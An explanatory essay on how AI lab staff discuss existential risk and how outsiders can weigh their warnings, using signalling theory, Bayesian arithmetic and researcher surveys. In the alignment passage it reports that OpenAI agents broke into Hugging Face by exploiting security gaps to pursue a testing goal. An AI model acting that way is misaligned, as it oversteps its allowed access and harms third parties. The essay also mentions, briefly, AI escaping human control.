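# How AI lab staff talk about existential risk, and what it shows about safety at their companies

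## The question and the terms it needs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Some staff at these companies believe AI could wipe out humanity, and they have said so in surveys, interviews, resignation posts and office jokes. Outsiders look to these remarks for evidence of how carefully the companies handle the danger, but they disagree about how strong that evidence is.

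In September 2026, current and former AI lab staff disagreed about existential risk. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and still works there, agreed in public and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%, as Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reported. Some people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind responded to the warnings with "Lol" and "Haaaaaa", according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian retelling of BBC interviews.

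### Belief, statement and conduct

Asking whether the labs "take extinction seriously" conflates what a lab's employees believe, what they say, and what the company does. Each of these can change while the others stay the same.

What lab staff say about existential risk may differ from what they believe. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and then express fear to him in private. If he is right, the public record understates their worry. Critics suspect that it overstates it. MyJoyOnline's *Dramatic insider warnings over AI fall flat with some in Silicon Valley* reports that George Arison, who runs the dating app Grindr, told the BBC that Anthropic's people might really believe their warnings, or might be making them to justify the company's valuation to investors. Coxon is reporting conversations he took part in, though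 nobody else can check them, while Arison is speculating from outside.

A company's conduct can also differ from its statements. Anthropic responded to the September alarm by saying that its models had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A sceptical column, TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, paired this claim with a report that the company had refused to let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, test its model Mythos 5.1 before release. Refusing a test doesn't mean the safeguards are weak, but it leaves outsiders with one less way to check them.

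The gap between belief and conduct is odder, because a company can stop work after a scare even if most of its staff are unconcerned, and can keep building even if most of them are afraid. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well. Yet Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reports that OpenAI said it had recently slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* gives three reasons why frightened staff might keep building. They think the benefits outweigh the risk, they think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, or they expect a less careful rival to get there first. Even someone who rejects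 all three arguments can see that people who accept them aren't lying about being afraid.

### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People who warn of extinction usually mean it literally. "It really is about literally everyone on the planet dying," Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Others include outcomes that some people survive. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that same week, wrote that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without better safety methods, and that "most people could die". A superintelligence is an AI system that far outstrips people at nearly everything. His scenario counts as existential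 even with survivors, because the loss of control would be permanent.

p(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It resembles a weather forecast, and it fails in the way a bad forecast does: a 30% chance of rain means little until you know which town, which day and whether drizzle counts. People who offer a p(doom) often leave out the outcome, the time span or both. Hubinger supplied them (all humans dead, ten years). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a figure that Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* repeats with no date attached and no account of how bad that is.

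The time span matters when comparing these estimates. Axios also cites Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, for a 10–20% chance of extinction, again without a date. The commentator Andrew Doyle reports that Hinton was talking about the next thirty years. If we assume that the risk is the same every year, a probability *p* over *T* years is equivalent to 1 − (1 − *p*)^(10/*T*) per decade, so Hinton's 10% becomes about 3.5% and his 20% about 7%. Hubinger is therefore clearly more worried than Hinton, although without dates his number looks like the low end of Hinton's range.

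That calculation is artificial, since most people who give these figures expect the danger to arrive with a particular kind of system, not to be spread evenly over time. People also revise their figures. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

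Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that her estimate of the risk was "not zero" and that anything more exact would be a guess. Axios makes a similar point about the labs, where 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* goes further, calling the risk unquantifiable and the percentage guesswork made to look mathematical. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim has to be one that somebody could prove or disprove. The critics are right that nobody has measured anything, but a guess of 10% is still useful evidence of what lab staff believe, because it shows that the person wouldn't be astonished if it happened.

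Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Managers face a similar problem with people. Call-centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they close, for example, may hang up on customers. An AI example came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Big Technology describes them as exploiting the site's security gaps in pursuit of a testing goal. Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* points out that this sort of misalignment does not require malice. Hubinger complained that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

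Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human work. Big Technology calls this a research goal and says it is not inevitable, while NDTV says that AI firms already report signs of it. Both accounts can be true if models are helping to build their successors while people still run the work. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low, but that he worries about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. A lab employee can therefore say, without contradiction, that current models pose little risk and that future ones could threaten humanity. Quoting only one of these claims would misrepresent the employee's view.

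Safety culture, a term from older industries, is the set of shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals. In a restaurant, it determines whether a cook throws out doubtful chicken on a busy night when the head chef is out of the room. Safety climate is how much priority employees think their organisation gives to safety, as measured by a survey. The restaurant could measure it by asking every cook, anonymously, whether the boss would back them for throwing out the chicken. When Jan Leike, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, he said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to judge the culture, but a climate survey would have asked all employees, including those who stayed.

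Talk of doom, unlike talk of safety culture, began in a very small community. NDTV traces it to the web forum LessWrong and to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which set out how an AI smarter than people might escape their control. The idea soon reached AI researchers, and Semafor notes an influential 2016 paper on AI safety that Christiano wrote with Amodei, years before either was well known in Washington. Hinton left Google in 2023, the same year the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By September 2026, Coxon's resignation post had drawn over 110 million views. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted a Democratic senator on a "blind race to build a death machine first", and a Republican congresswoman wanted a special session of Congress. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years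 at DeepMind, told the BBC that staff in the industry joked about the idea partly because they had been hearing it for years.

### Who "lab staff" are

Safety staff, such as Hubinger, work mainly on reducing risk. Capabilities staff work mainly on making models more capable. Coxon was one of them and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast amount of data. Labs also have product staff, who turn models into things that customers pay for; policy staff, who deal with governments and draft rules for how people may use the models; and executives, who divide money and computing power among these groups.

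There are few reliable public counts of each group, so even large numbers of worried employees are hard to interpret. Ghaffary reports that more than 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition in late July 2026 for a mechanism to slow AI development. Nobody can convert that number into a share of the workforce without knowing how many others saw the petition and declined to sign, or which teams the signatures came from.

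An individual employee is an even less reliable guide. The public hears from the employees who resigned, posted or spoke to a reporter. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people observed aren't typical of the whole group. It can make staff look more worried than they are, or less. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he quit, so for three years an observer counting public warnings would have counted him among the unworried. Employees may also stay silent for social reasons. A podcast summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi describes "doomer" as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for a pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. The summary adds that technical safety work seems better protected from the stigma. If so, safety staff can voice fears that would lower a product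 manager's standing.

Seniority may also matter. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, junior engineers' jokes are weak evidence about the people who make the decisions. But he too sees only part of his company, and as a safety researcher he probably hears more worried conversations than most employees do. By contrast, Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths.

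The Algorithmic Bridge divides the staff of every AI company into people who build superhuman AI because they fear what happens without them, and people who build it because they can't imagine anything better to do. This is a commentator's rough division, with no count of either group, but it explains how two honest employees of the same firm could give opposite accounts of what "we" believe. Qureshi's guest, the writer Jasmine Sun, argues that so few people have the skill to build frontier AI that their personal beliefs bear on decisions that could affect a whole civilisation. By that argument, one researcher's opinion matters more than it would at an ordinary firm, but it isn't necessarily typical of the lab's staff.

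### What serious handling would look like

The standard for judging a company's conduct shouldn't depend on anyone's tone. A company that met the standard below for mundane reasons, such as fear of lawsuits, would still be handling the risk.

The first term is resources, meaning the people, money and computing power that go to safety work, compared with what goes to making models more capable. A head count alone can mislead, because even a large safety team can do little research if it can't get computing time for its experiments.

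Authority to stop work means being able to halt a training run or a release and keep one's job afterwards. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't yet know how to make it safe. Most passengers would expect that official to ground the project, and would be puzzled to learn of the problem from a social media post. The comparison is a little unfair to Hubinger, who was talking about systems that don't exist yet, but his post leaves open whether anyone in his position has that authority.

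Tests matter most when a company has committed in advance to act on the results. A company can make that commitment in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. It also matters who does the testing. More than 100 people working in AI signed a letter asking that outside evaluators be "meaningfully independent" of the developers, Mesazhi reports. Anthropic has said it will bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a timetable for outside evaluation.

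Disclosure means telling outsiders what the company would rather keep private, such as failed tests, security breaches and missing plans. Hubinger's admission about alignment was a disclosure in this sense. He pointed to Anthropic's own Risk Report for his view of present models. A company document counts for more here than an employee's post, because the post depends on one person's willingness to write it.

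A company's commitment to safety is hardest to fake when it accepts a delay that hurts its own business. Such delays are becoming harder to accept. Ghaffary notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both close to selling shares to the public, which is likely to bring pressure to commercialise faster. *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (Abraham and Kalia, 2026) reports that in mid-September Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI, with support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-founded the company Adaption, asked why leaders who control the technology don't act on their concerns in their daily work. The labs can fairly reply that a company slowing down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But a company that offers to slow down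 if everyone else does gives up nothing until everyone else agrees. OpenAI's paused training is therefore better evidence of commitment than Altman's endorsement, though how much better depends on how long the pause lasted and what the company gave up for it.

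## What a statement can and cannot reveal

Since the 1970s, economists have studied why an act that takes money or effort is better evidence than a statement that takes neither, mostly in hiring and bargaining. Their results help estimate how much a remark about extinction should change an outsider's opinion of a lab.

### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without sacrifice and that nobody can check or enforce. Most of what lab staff say about extinction fits that definition. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk can still have value, because listeners act on what they hear and their actions can help or hurt the speaker.

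Their example is Sally, who is applying to a company called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and doesn't know whether Sally's ability is high or low. Suppose an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one. Then she tells Rayco the truth, and Rayco believes her, because a wrong placement would hurt them both. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work. Sally wants that job whatever her ability, so she claims high ability and Rayco learns nothing.

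When a lab researcher warns a colleague about a model's odd behaviour so that they can choose the next experiment together, the researcher is like Sally in the first version. A chief executive who assures legislators that his company takes the risk of extinction seriously is closer to the second version, because a careless company would also want them to believe that. Coxon's claim about private fears matters because, if he reported those conversations accurately, the executives had less to gain from giving a false impression when they spoke privately.

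Most real conversations fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a listener whose interests partly overlap. In the model, the sender can credibly report only a range that contains the true value.

In an invented example, a company privately knows how dangerous its work is on a scale from 0 to 100, and outsiders consider every value equally likely. The company wants outsiders to believe a figure 10 points below the truth, which is low enough to avoid heavy regulation but not so low that they ignore a hazard that could ruin the company too. Exact figures from the company are useless here, because if outsiders added 10 points to correct for the bias, the company would report a figure 20 points below the truth.

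A cruder code works, in which the company says "serious" when the true figure is above 70 and "manageable" when it is below. Outsiders then guess the middle of the range, which is 85 or 35. A company at 80 would like them to believe 70, but 85 is closer to that than 35 is, so it truthfully says "serious". The cut-off is at 70 because a company there wants outsiders to believe 60, which is halfway between 35 and 85. Three grades of warning become credible if the bias is 5 points, but none are credible if it is 25 or more.

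A vague answer from a lab isn't necessarily an evasion. When Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind called the risk "not zero", she may have said as much as a person with mixed motives can credibly say. It may also be true, as she said, that she didn't know anything more exact.

A listener can always ignore cheap talk. If Rayco ignores Sally, she might as well make random noises, which gives him no reason to start listening. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium (in an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone). Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd when two people share a language and an interest in being understood. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Someone who dismisses every warning from a lab as marketing is consistent, but gives up the chance to learn anything from the labs' staff.

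The models also assume that people lie whenever it benefits them, which overstates how often people lie. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk beforehand did better than ruthlessly self-interested bargainers could do in theory. They attribute this to some people telling the truth even when they have a reason to lie.

Some statements are harder to fake than ordinary talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum and verifiable information as the other. A company's disclosures to investors fall between the two, because a false one can lead to a lawsuit.

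### What makes a signal costly enough

A costly signal is an act that is harder or more expensive for someone who lacks the quality it is meant to show. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which Spence asked how an employer could learn about an applicant from a degree even if the degree taught nothing useful.

In his example, half-hearted workers (his Group I) are worth 1 to an employer and productive workers (Group II) are worth 2. An amount of education *y* costs Group I workers *y* but Group II workers only *y*/2, since they find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker who studies nets 2 − *y\**, so won't study if *y\** is more than 1. A Group II worker who studies nets 2 − *y\**/2, so will study if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and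 the employer can trust the degree.

The degree separates the groups only because education costs them different amounts. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the degree would carry no information, however expensive it was.

For a lab, the hidden quality is how seriously it handles the risk, and the reward for appearing serious might be lighter regulation or easier recruiting. A pause in training separates serious labs from unserious ones only if the reward is worth more than a serious lab loses by pausing and less than an unserious one loses. Both may lose the same revenue per week, but the serious lab loses less overall because it values the extra time for safety work. If an unserious lab is so rich that it hardly notices a two-week pause, the pause is mostly evidence of wealth.

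Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier labs speak to the same regulators, reporters and recruits year after year, so a lie told now could harm them later. That is some reason to believe what they say, provided somebody keeps track and can penalize them for breaking a promise.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds:

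- Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, that is embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start, as when a company builds an expensive testing facility.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs are paid up front but can be recovered over time, as when a company invests in models whose workings people can understand.

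Tying hands is the easiest of these for an insincere company to use, because the company loses nothing until somebody catches it breaking its word. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which assesses several systems of AI governance, finds that no institution can compel a frontier lab to change, delay or withdraw a release, and that the labs revise their commitments unilaterally. A published safety framework is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if a regulator could enforce it.

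A signal of good intentions can become unreliable over time, even if the sender gave up a lot to send it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss how the United States might convince rival states that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which the gains from breaking a promise grow until they far exceed anything the state sacrificed earlier, so an aggressive state could behave well until then. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which the state was peaceful when it sent the signal but its leaders, or their aims, later changed.

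Their paper is about governments, but both problems apply to companies. A lab that gives up a month's revenue today may behave differently when a month's lead could be worth a hundred times as much, and a board can replace the chief executive who made the promise. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises a related concern, that perverse incentives can change what a signal means. If customers or officials start to reward companies for sounding worried, careless companies will learn to sound worried too.

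### How far a remark should move an outsider

Bayes' rule turns these ideas into arithmetic. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that a lab is serious, meaning it devotes enough resources, authority and testing to safety and accepts delays when it needs to.

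The figures here are invented. Suppose an outsider initially thinks a lab has a 30% chance of being serious, or odds of 30 to 70. The lab then warns that AI could cause extinction. If 80% of serious labs and 60% of unserious ones make such warnings, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33. The new odds are 40 to 70, a probability of about 36%.

In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, 30 are serious, and 24 of those issue warnings. Of the 70 unserious labs, 42 issue warnings. So 24 of the 66 labs that warn are serious, which is again about 36%.

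Suppose instead that the lab makes a sacrifice, such as cancelling a profitable release, and that 30% of serious labs would do this but only 5% of unserious ones. The likelihood ratio is 6, and the probability that the lab is serious rises to 72%. Serious labs make such sacrifices much less often than they issue warnings, but a sacrifice is far better evidence because unserious labs rarely make one.

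| What the outsider observes (invented figures) | Serious labs | Unserious labs | Likelihood ratio | Chance the lab is serious, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning about extinction | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 36% |
| No warning | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 18% |
| A real sacrifice | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72% |
| No sacrifice | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Staff joke about doom | 50% | 50% | 1 | 30% |

The joke is not evidence of which kind of lab someone works at, because it is equally common in both. This would be true whether 90% of staff at each told it or 5%. An outsider who finds the joke chilling or reassuring is assuming that staff at one kind of lab tell it more often, and should be able to explain why.

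Nobody has measured the real percentages, and disagreements about the labs' warnings are largely disagreements about what those percentages are. A critic who thinks that warnings are a sales technique might reverse the first row and assume that 60% of serious labs and 80% of unserious ones issue them. The same warning would then lower the probability that a lab is serious from 30% to 24%.

The value of a statement as evidence depends as much on the hypothesis being tested as on the percentages. An employee who forfeits equity to speak out gives strong evidence that they are afraid. This doesn't show that their employer is careful, and if they left because the company was reckless, it is evidence that the employer is not.

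### Ten warnings from one cause

Outsiders usually hear more than one warning. If an outsider hears ten and treats each as independent evidence, the combined likelihood ratio is 1.33 to the tenth power, or about 17.8. That raises their estimate of the chance that the lab is serious from 30% to about 88%.

That calculation is right only if the warnings are independent, meaning that once we know what kind of lab it is, hearing one warning doesn't make the others more likely. If all ten came from one cause, such as an instruction from the communications department, anyone who heard the first could have predicted the other nine, so the probability would stay near 36%. If the ten came from three independent causes, it would be about 50%.

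People are bad at correcting for reports that share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people double-count such reports, so their beliefs swing too far when a story is retold. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, found in four experiments that participants were as confident in a conclusion drawn from a false consensus as in one supported by several independent primary sources. People can avoid this error. In follow-up work described in RealKM's *Research explores how we choose what to believe*, participants found the true consensus more convincing once they understood that the pollsters behind it had gathered their evidence separately.

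Dozens of news reports repeated Coxon's post during the alarm of September 2026, but together they count as only one statement. Hubinger's agreement added something, because he was speaking from his own position inside the company, but his and Coxon's views are hardly independent. They worked at the same lab, and the arguments that AI could cause extinction had circulated among AI researchers for over a decade. Their posts are two pieces of evidence about what Anthropic's staff believe, but they amount to less than two independent assessments of whether the arguments are sound. The same applies to sceptics. If staff at three companies laugh at a doom joke they all saw on the same social network, their laughter shouldn't be counted as three separate assessments of the risk.

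### Why staff beliefs don't add up to company conduct

Even if an outsider knew that every employee at a lab was responsible and feared extinction, they still wouldn't know how the lab behaves. Vojta Kovařík, an AI safety researcher, argues that a company can be irresponsible even when its employees are responsible.

Kovařík begins by arguing that bankruptcy and destroying the world are equally bad for a company financially, because it loses everything either way. A company that cared only about money would therefore rather run a 5% risk of ending the world than a 10% risk of bankruptcy (the percentages are only illustrative). Its employees would presumably prefer the risk of bankruptcy. Kovařík describes several ways the company might run the risk of ending the world anyway, none of which requires anyone to have bad intentions.

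The simplest way a company can end up with staff who are calm about extinction is selective hiring. It can recruit people who don't believe in the danger, who are too shy to object, or whose circumstances make them compliant. This can happen without the company intending it, because applicants also select themselves. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join. If so, those who do join are calm partly because more worried people stayed away.

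Companies can also compartmentalise information. If one isolated team studies the dangers and everyone else builds products, a product engineer can truthfully say that she has seen nothing alarming. Kovařík adds that a company could tolerate a team that knows about the risk, as long as it keeps the team isolated and replaces its members before they make friends. Cutting the team's funding might work as well as firing people.

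Dissenting alone is also difficult. Twenty engineers on a dangerous training run might all want to stop it, at a company that could replace four of them without much delay, but not ten. An engineer who refuses alone loses their job without stopping the run. If ten refuse together, the run ends and they probably keep their jobs. Each would therefore refuse if confident that nine others would, but without that confidence all twenty may keep working. An outsider who saw them working would wrongly infer that they approved.

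A petition shows signatories how many others agree, which is one reason to take the July petition by lab employees seriously. Kovařík also points out that individual refusal has an effect because it delays the company, which must then hire someone less skilled. If the replacement were as skilled, the company would have hired them already.

He offers all this to show that such a company could exist, and says he doesn't know which of these mechanisms matter in real labs. People can also act more safely than their beliefs would suggest, since an indifferent engineer who follows a strict release rule is safer than a frightened one who has no rule to follow.

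Investigators could test each mechanism separately. They could compare the views of people who took jobs at a lab with the views of people who turned them down. They could find out whether engineers outside the safety teams are allowed to read the results of dangerous-capability tests, and whether people who object keep their budgets and computing time. Part of this work has begun. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a survey of companies with sixteen questions about whistleblowing policies and three about how they use models internally.

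Investigators testing the claim that AI labs filter out worried staff would need to decide in advance what would count against it. A lab could filter staff without a written policy, just as a company can discriminate in hiring without one, so finding no such policy proves little. But investigators who propose a subtler mechanism every time they find no evidence will end up accusing labs that have done nothing wrong.

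### "A rival would be worse"

Even without pressure from the company, many employees who fear AI have a reason to stay. They think a less careful rival would take their lab's place if it slowed down or went bankrupt. A leading lab can lobby for good laws and demonstrate cheap safety measures that others might copy, but only while it stays in business.

The argument could be correct, depending on how much safer the lab is and how much its presence speeds up everyone else. In another invented example, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% if any other company builds superintelligence first and 15% if lab X does. If X joins the race and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to about 18.3%. But if competition from X makes every company hurry, and this adds more than 1.7 percentage points to the risk, the world would be safer without X, even if its staff are right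 that it is the most careful lab.

The labs seem to differ in how careful they are. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its index and ranked it first in five of six areas, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also near the top. This supports the premise that some rivals would be worse, but it doesn't show that the best lab is careful enough. The premise must also be false for the least careful lab, though its staff may believe it as sincerely as staff elsewhere.

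Competition also appears to add risk. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow. A careful lab could in principle lead its rivals to raise their standards, but only if they see some advantage in copying it.

Finally, the lab has to use its position well when the time comes. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leadership of breaking or quietly dropping safety commitments, and concludes that employees should treat the company as an ordinary lab in a race. If even part of this is right, staff who stay because they believe Anthropic is different should check that belief.

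An individual employee can argue, more modestly, that staying may reduce risk even at a bad company. Someone who leaves a safety team loses access to the company's models and meetings, and the replacement may care less about safety. This argument is plausible from a researcher who can point to a flawed test she fixed or a release she delayed. It is much weaker from someone who mainly makes models more capable, because the supposed benefit then depends on influence that person might have one day. Leaving also has benefits, since it slows the company down and can alert people outside.

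Both versions of the argument share the weakness that almost any event can seem to support them. An employee can take good news as evidence that staying works and bad news as evidence that the company badly needs responsible people. She could guard against this by writing down, before the next crisis, what the company would have to do to make her leave.

### How pay could bend beliefs

Motivated reasoning is the habit of demanding less proof for conclusions we like than for conclusions we dislike, usually without noticing. Someone who reasons this way isn't lying, so a test of sincerity won't detect it. A costly signal can show that a person truly believes AI will or won't kill everyone, but not how they came to believe it.

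Lab employees have a large financial stake in what they conclude about risk, so one would expect them to be complacent. An engineer who owns shares in the company would find it painful to conclude that her work endangers her children, and has a strong motive to look for a flaw in the argument. The claim that a rival would be worse is especially convenient because it lets her accept the danger and keep the job.

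Money could also make staff more alarmed. Shares in an AI company are worth more if investors expect its technology to be extremely powerful, and warnings that it could end the world imply that it will be. George Arison suspects that Anthropic's warnings support its valuation. He assumes the salesmanship is deliberate, but the same incentive could influence people who don't think of themselves as selling anything. Safety researchers have another reason to believe the danger is real, because their jobs exist because of it. People who resigned over the danger have a reason too, since they would hate to learn that they did so for nothing.

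The bias could raise or lower an employee's p(doom), so outsiders can't correct for it by simply adding or subtracting a few points. Looking for people who speak against their own interests doesn't help much either, because it is unclear which opinion serves those interests. A better test would follow the same employees over several years to see whether their estimates change when their shares vest or when they move from a safety team to a product team. Without such a study, outsiders should give less weight to any one employee's estimate, whether it is frightening or reassuring.

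## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers and lab staff

Researchers have been surveying AI scientists about catastrophe since 2016, but they usually find respondents through published papers, and frontier labs publish less than they once did. Outsiders therefore know much less about what lab staff believe than about what the AI field believes. The few studies that did reach lab staff included very few of them.

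### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how advanced AI might turn out, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The group ran the fourth wave in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the survey, AI Impacts sent emails to 19,874 addresses for researchers who had published in one of six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

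The general question about the worst outcomes was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Both figures also cover outcomes in which humanity survives but loses all say over its future, so neither is an estimate of extinction alone.

The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

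Worry seems to have grown, but probably by less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them reach 10%. AI Impacts asked the question in three versions, and across all three, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%. If slightly fewer worried people had replied, the median would have been below 10%. For comparison, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in the 2023 wave.

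In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. A lab employee who talks cheerfully about curing diseases may hold both too.

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts emailed in 2024 didn't reply, and their views could be quite different. If 51% of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more, but only 25% of those who didn't reply would have, the true share would be about 28%. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 wave for this kind of bias and found that most groups had replied at similar rates. That is reassuring about groups the surveyors could identify, but they couldn't check whether people's level of worry affected whether they replied.

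Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that people underrated it because they misunderstood it, perhaps because the group had described it too briefly. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to the question itself in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. A single median does hide that uncertainty, but the full spread of answers shows it clearly, with the middle half ranging from 1% to 25%.

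For learning about the labs, the survey's sample is a bigger problem than its question. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it recruited from. Outside experts may also be a poor substitute for these researchers. Portfolio mentions another project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. The survey answers were also already old when AI Impacts published them, and predate events such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

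### How wording moves the answer

Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. The dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts isn't sure why they differ so much, but thinks the different definitions and phrasing explain part of it. In the 2023 survey, the gap was 69 years.

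The extinction question has the same problem. In the 2023 wave, respondents who got the general version gave a median of 5%, while those asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI gave a median of 10%. The second figure can't logically be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Perhaps naming the cause made the outcome easier to picture. The twofold difference between versions is as large as the whole rise in the median from 2023 to 2024.

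The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual, and five of them more than 10% even with pragmatic safeguards. "Catastrophic" included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without killing anyone, so these results are not directly comparable to a 10% chance of extinction with no deadline.

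Specialists in AI safety have long given higher figures, and their answers also depend on the wording. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risks, and 44 replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. Respondents could count a future in which everyone lived but most of humanity's potential went to waste, so these figures aren't estimates of extinction risk either.

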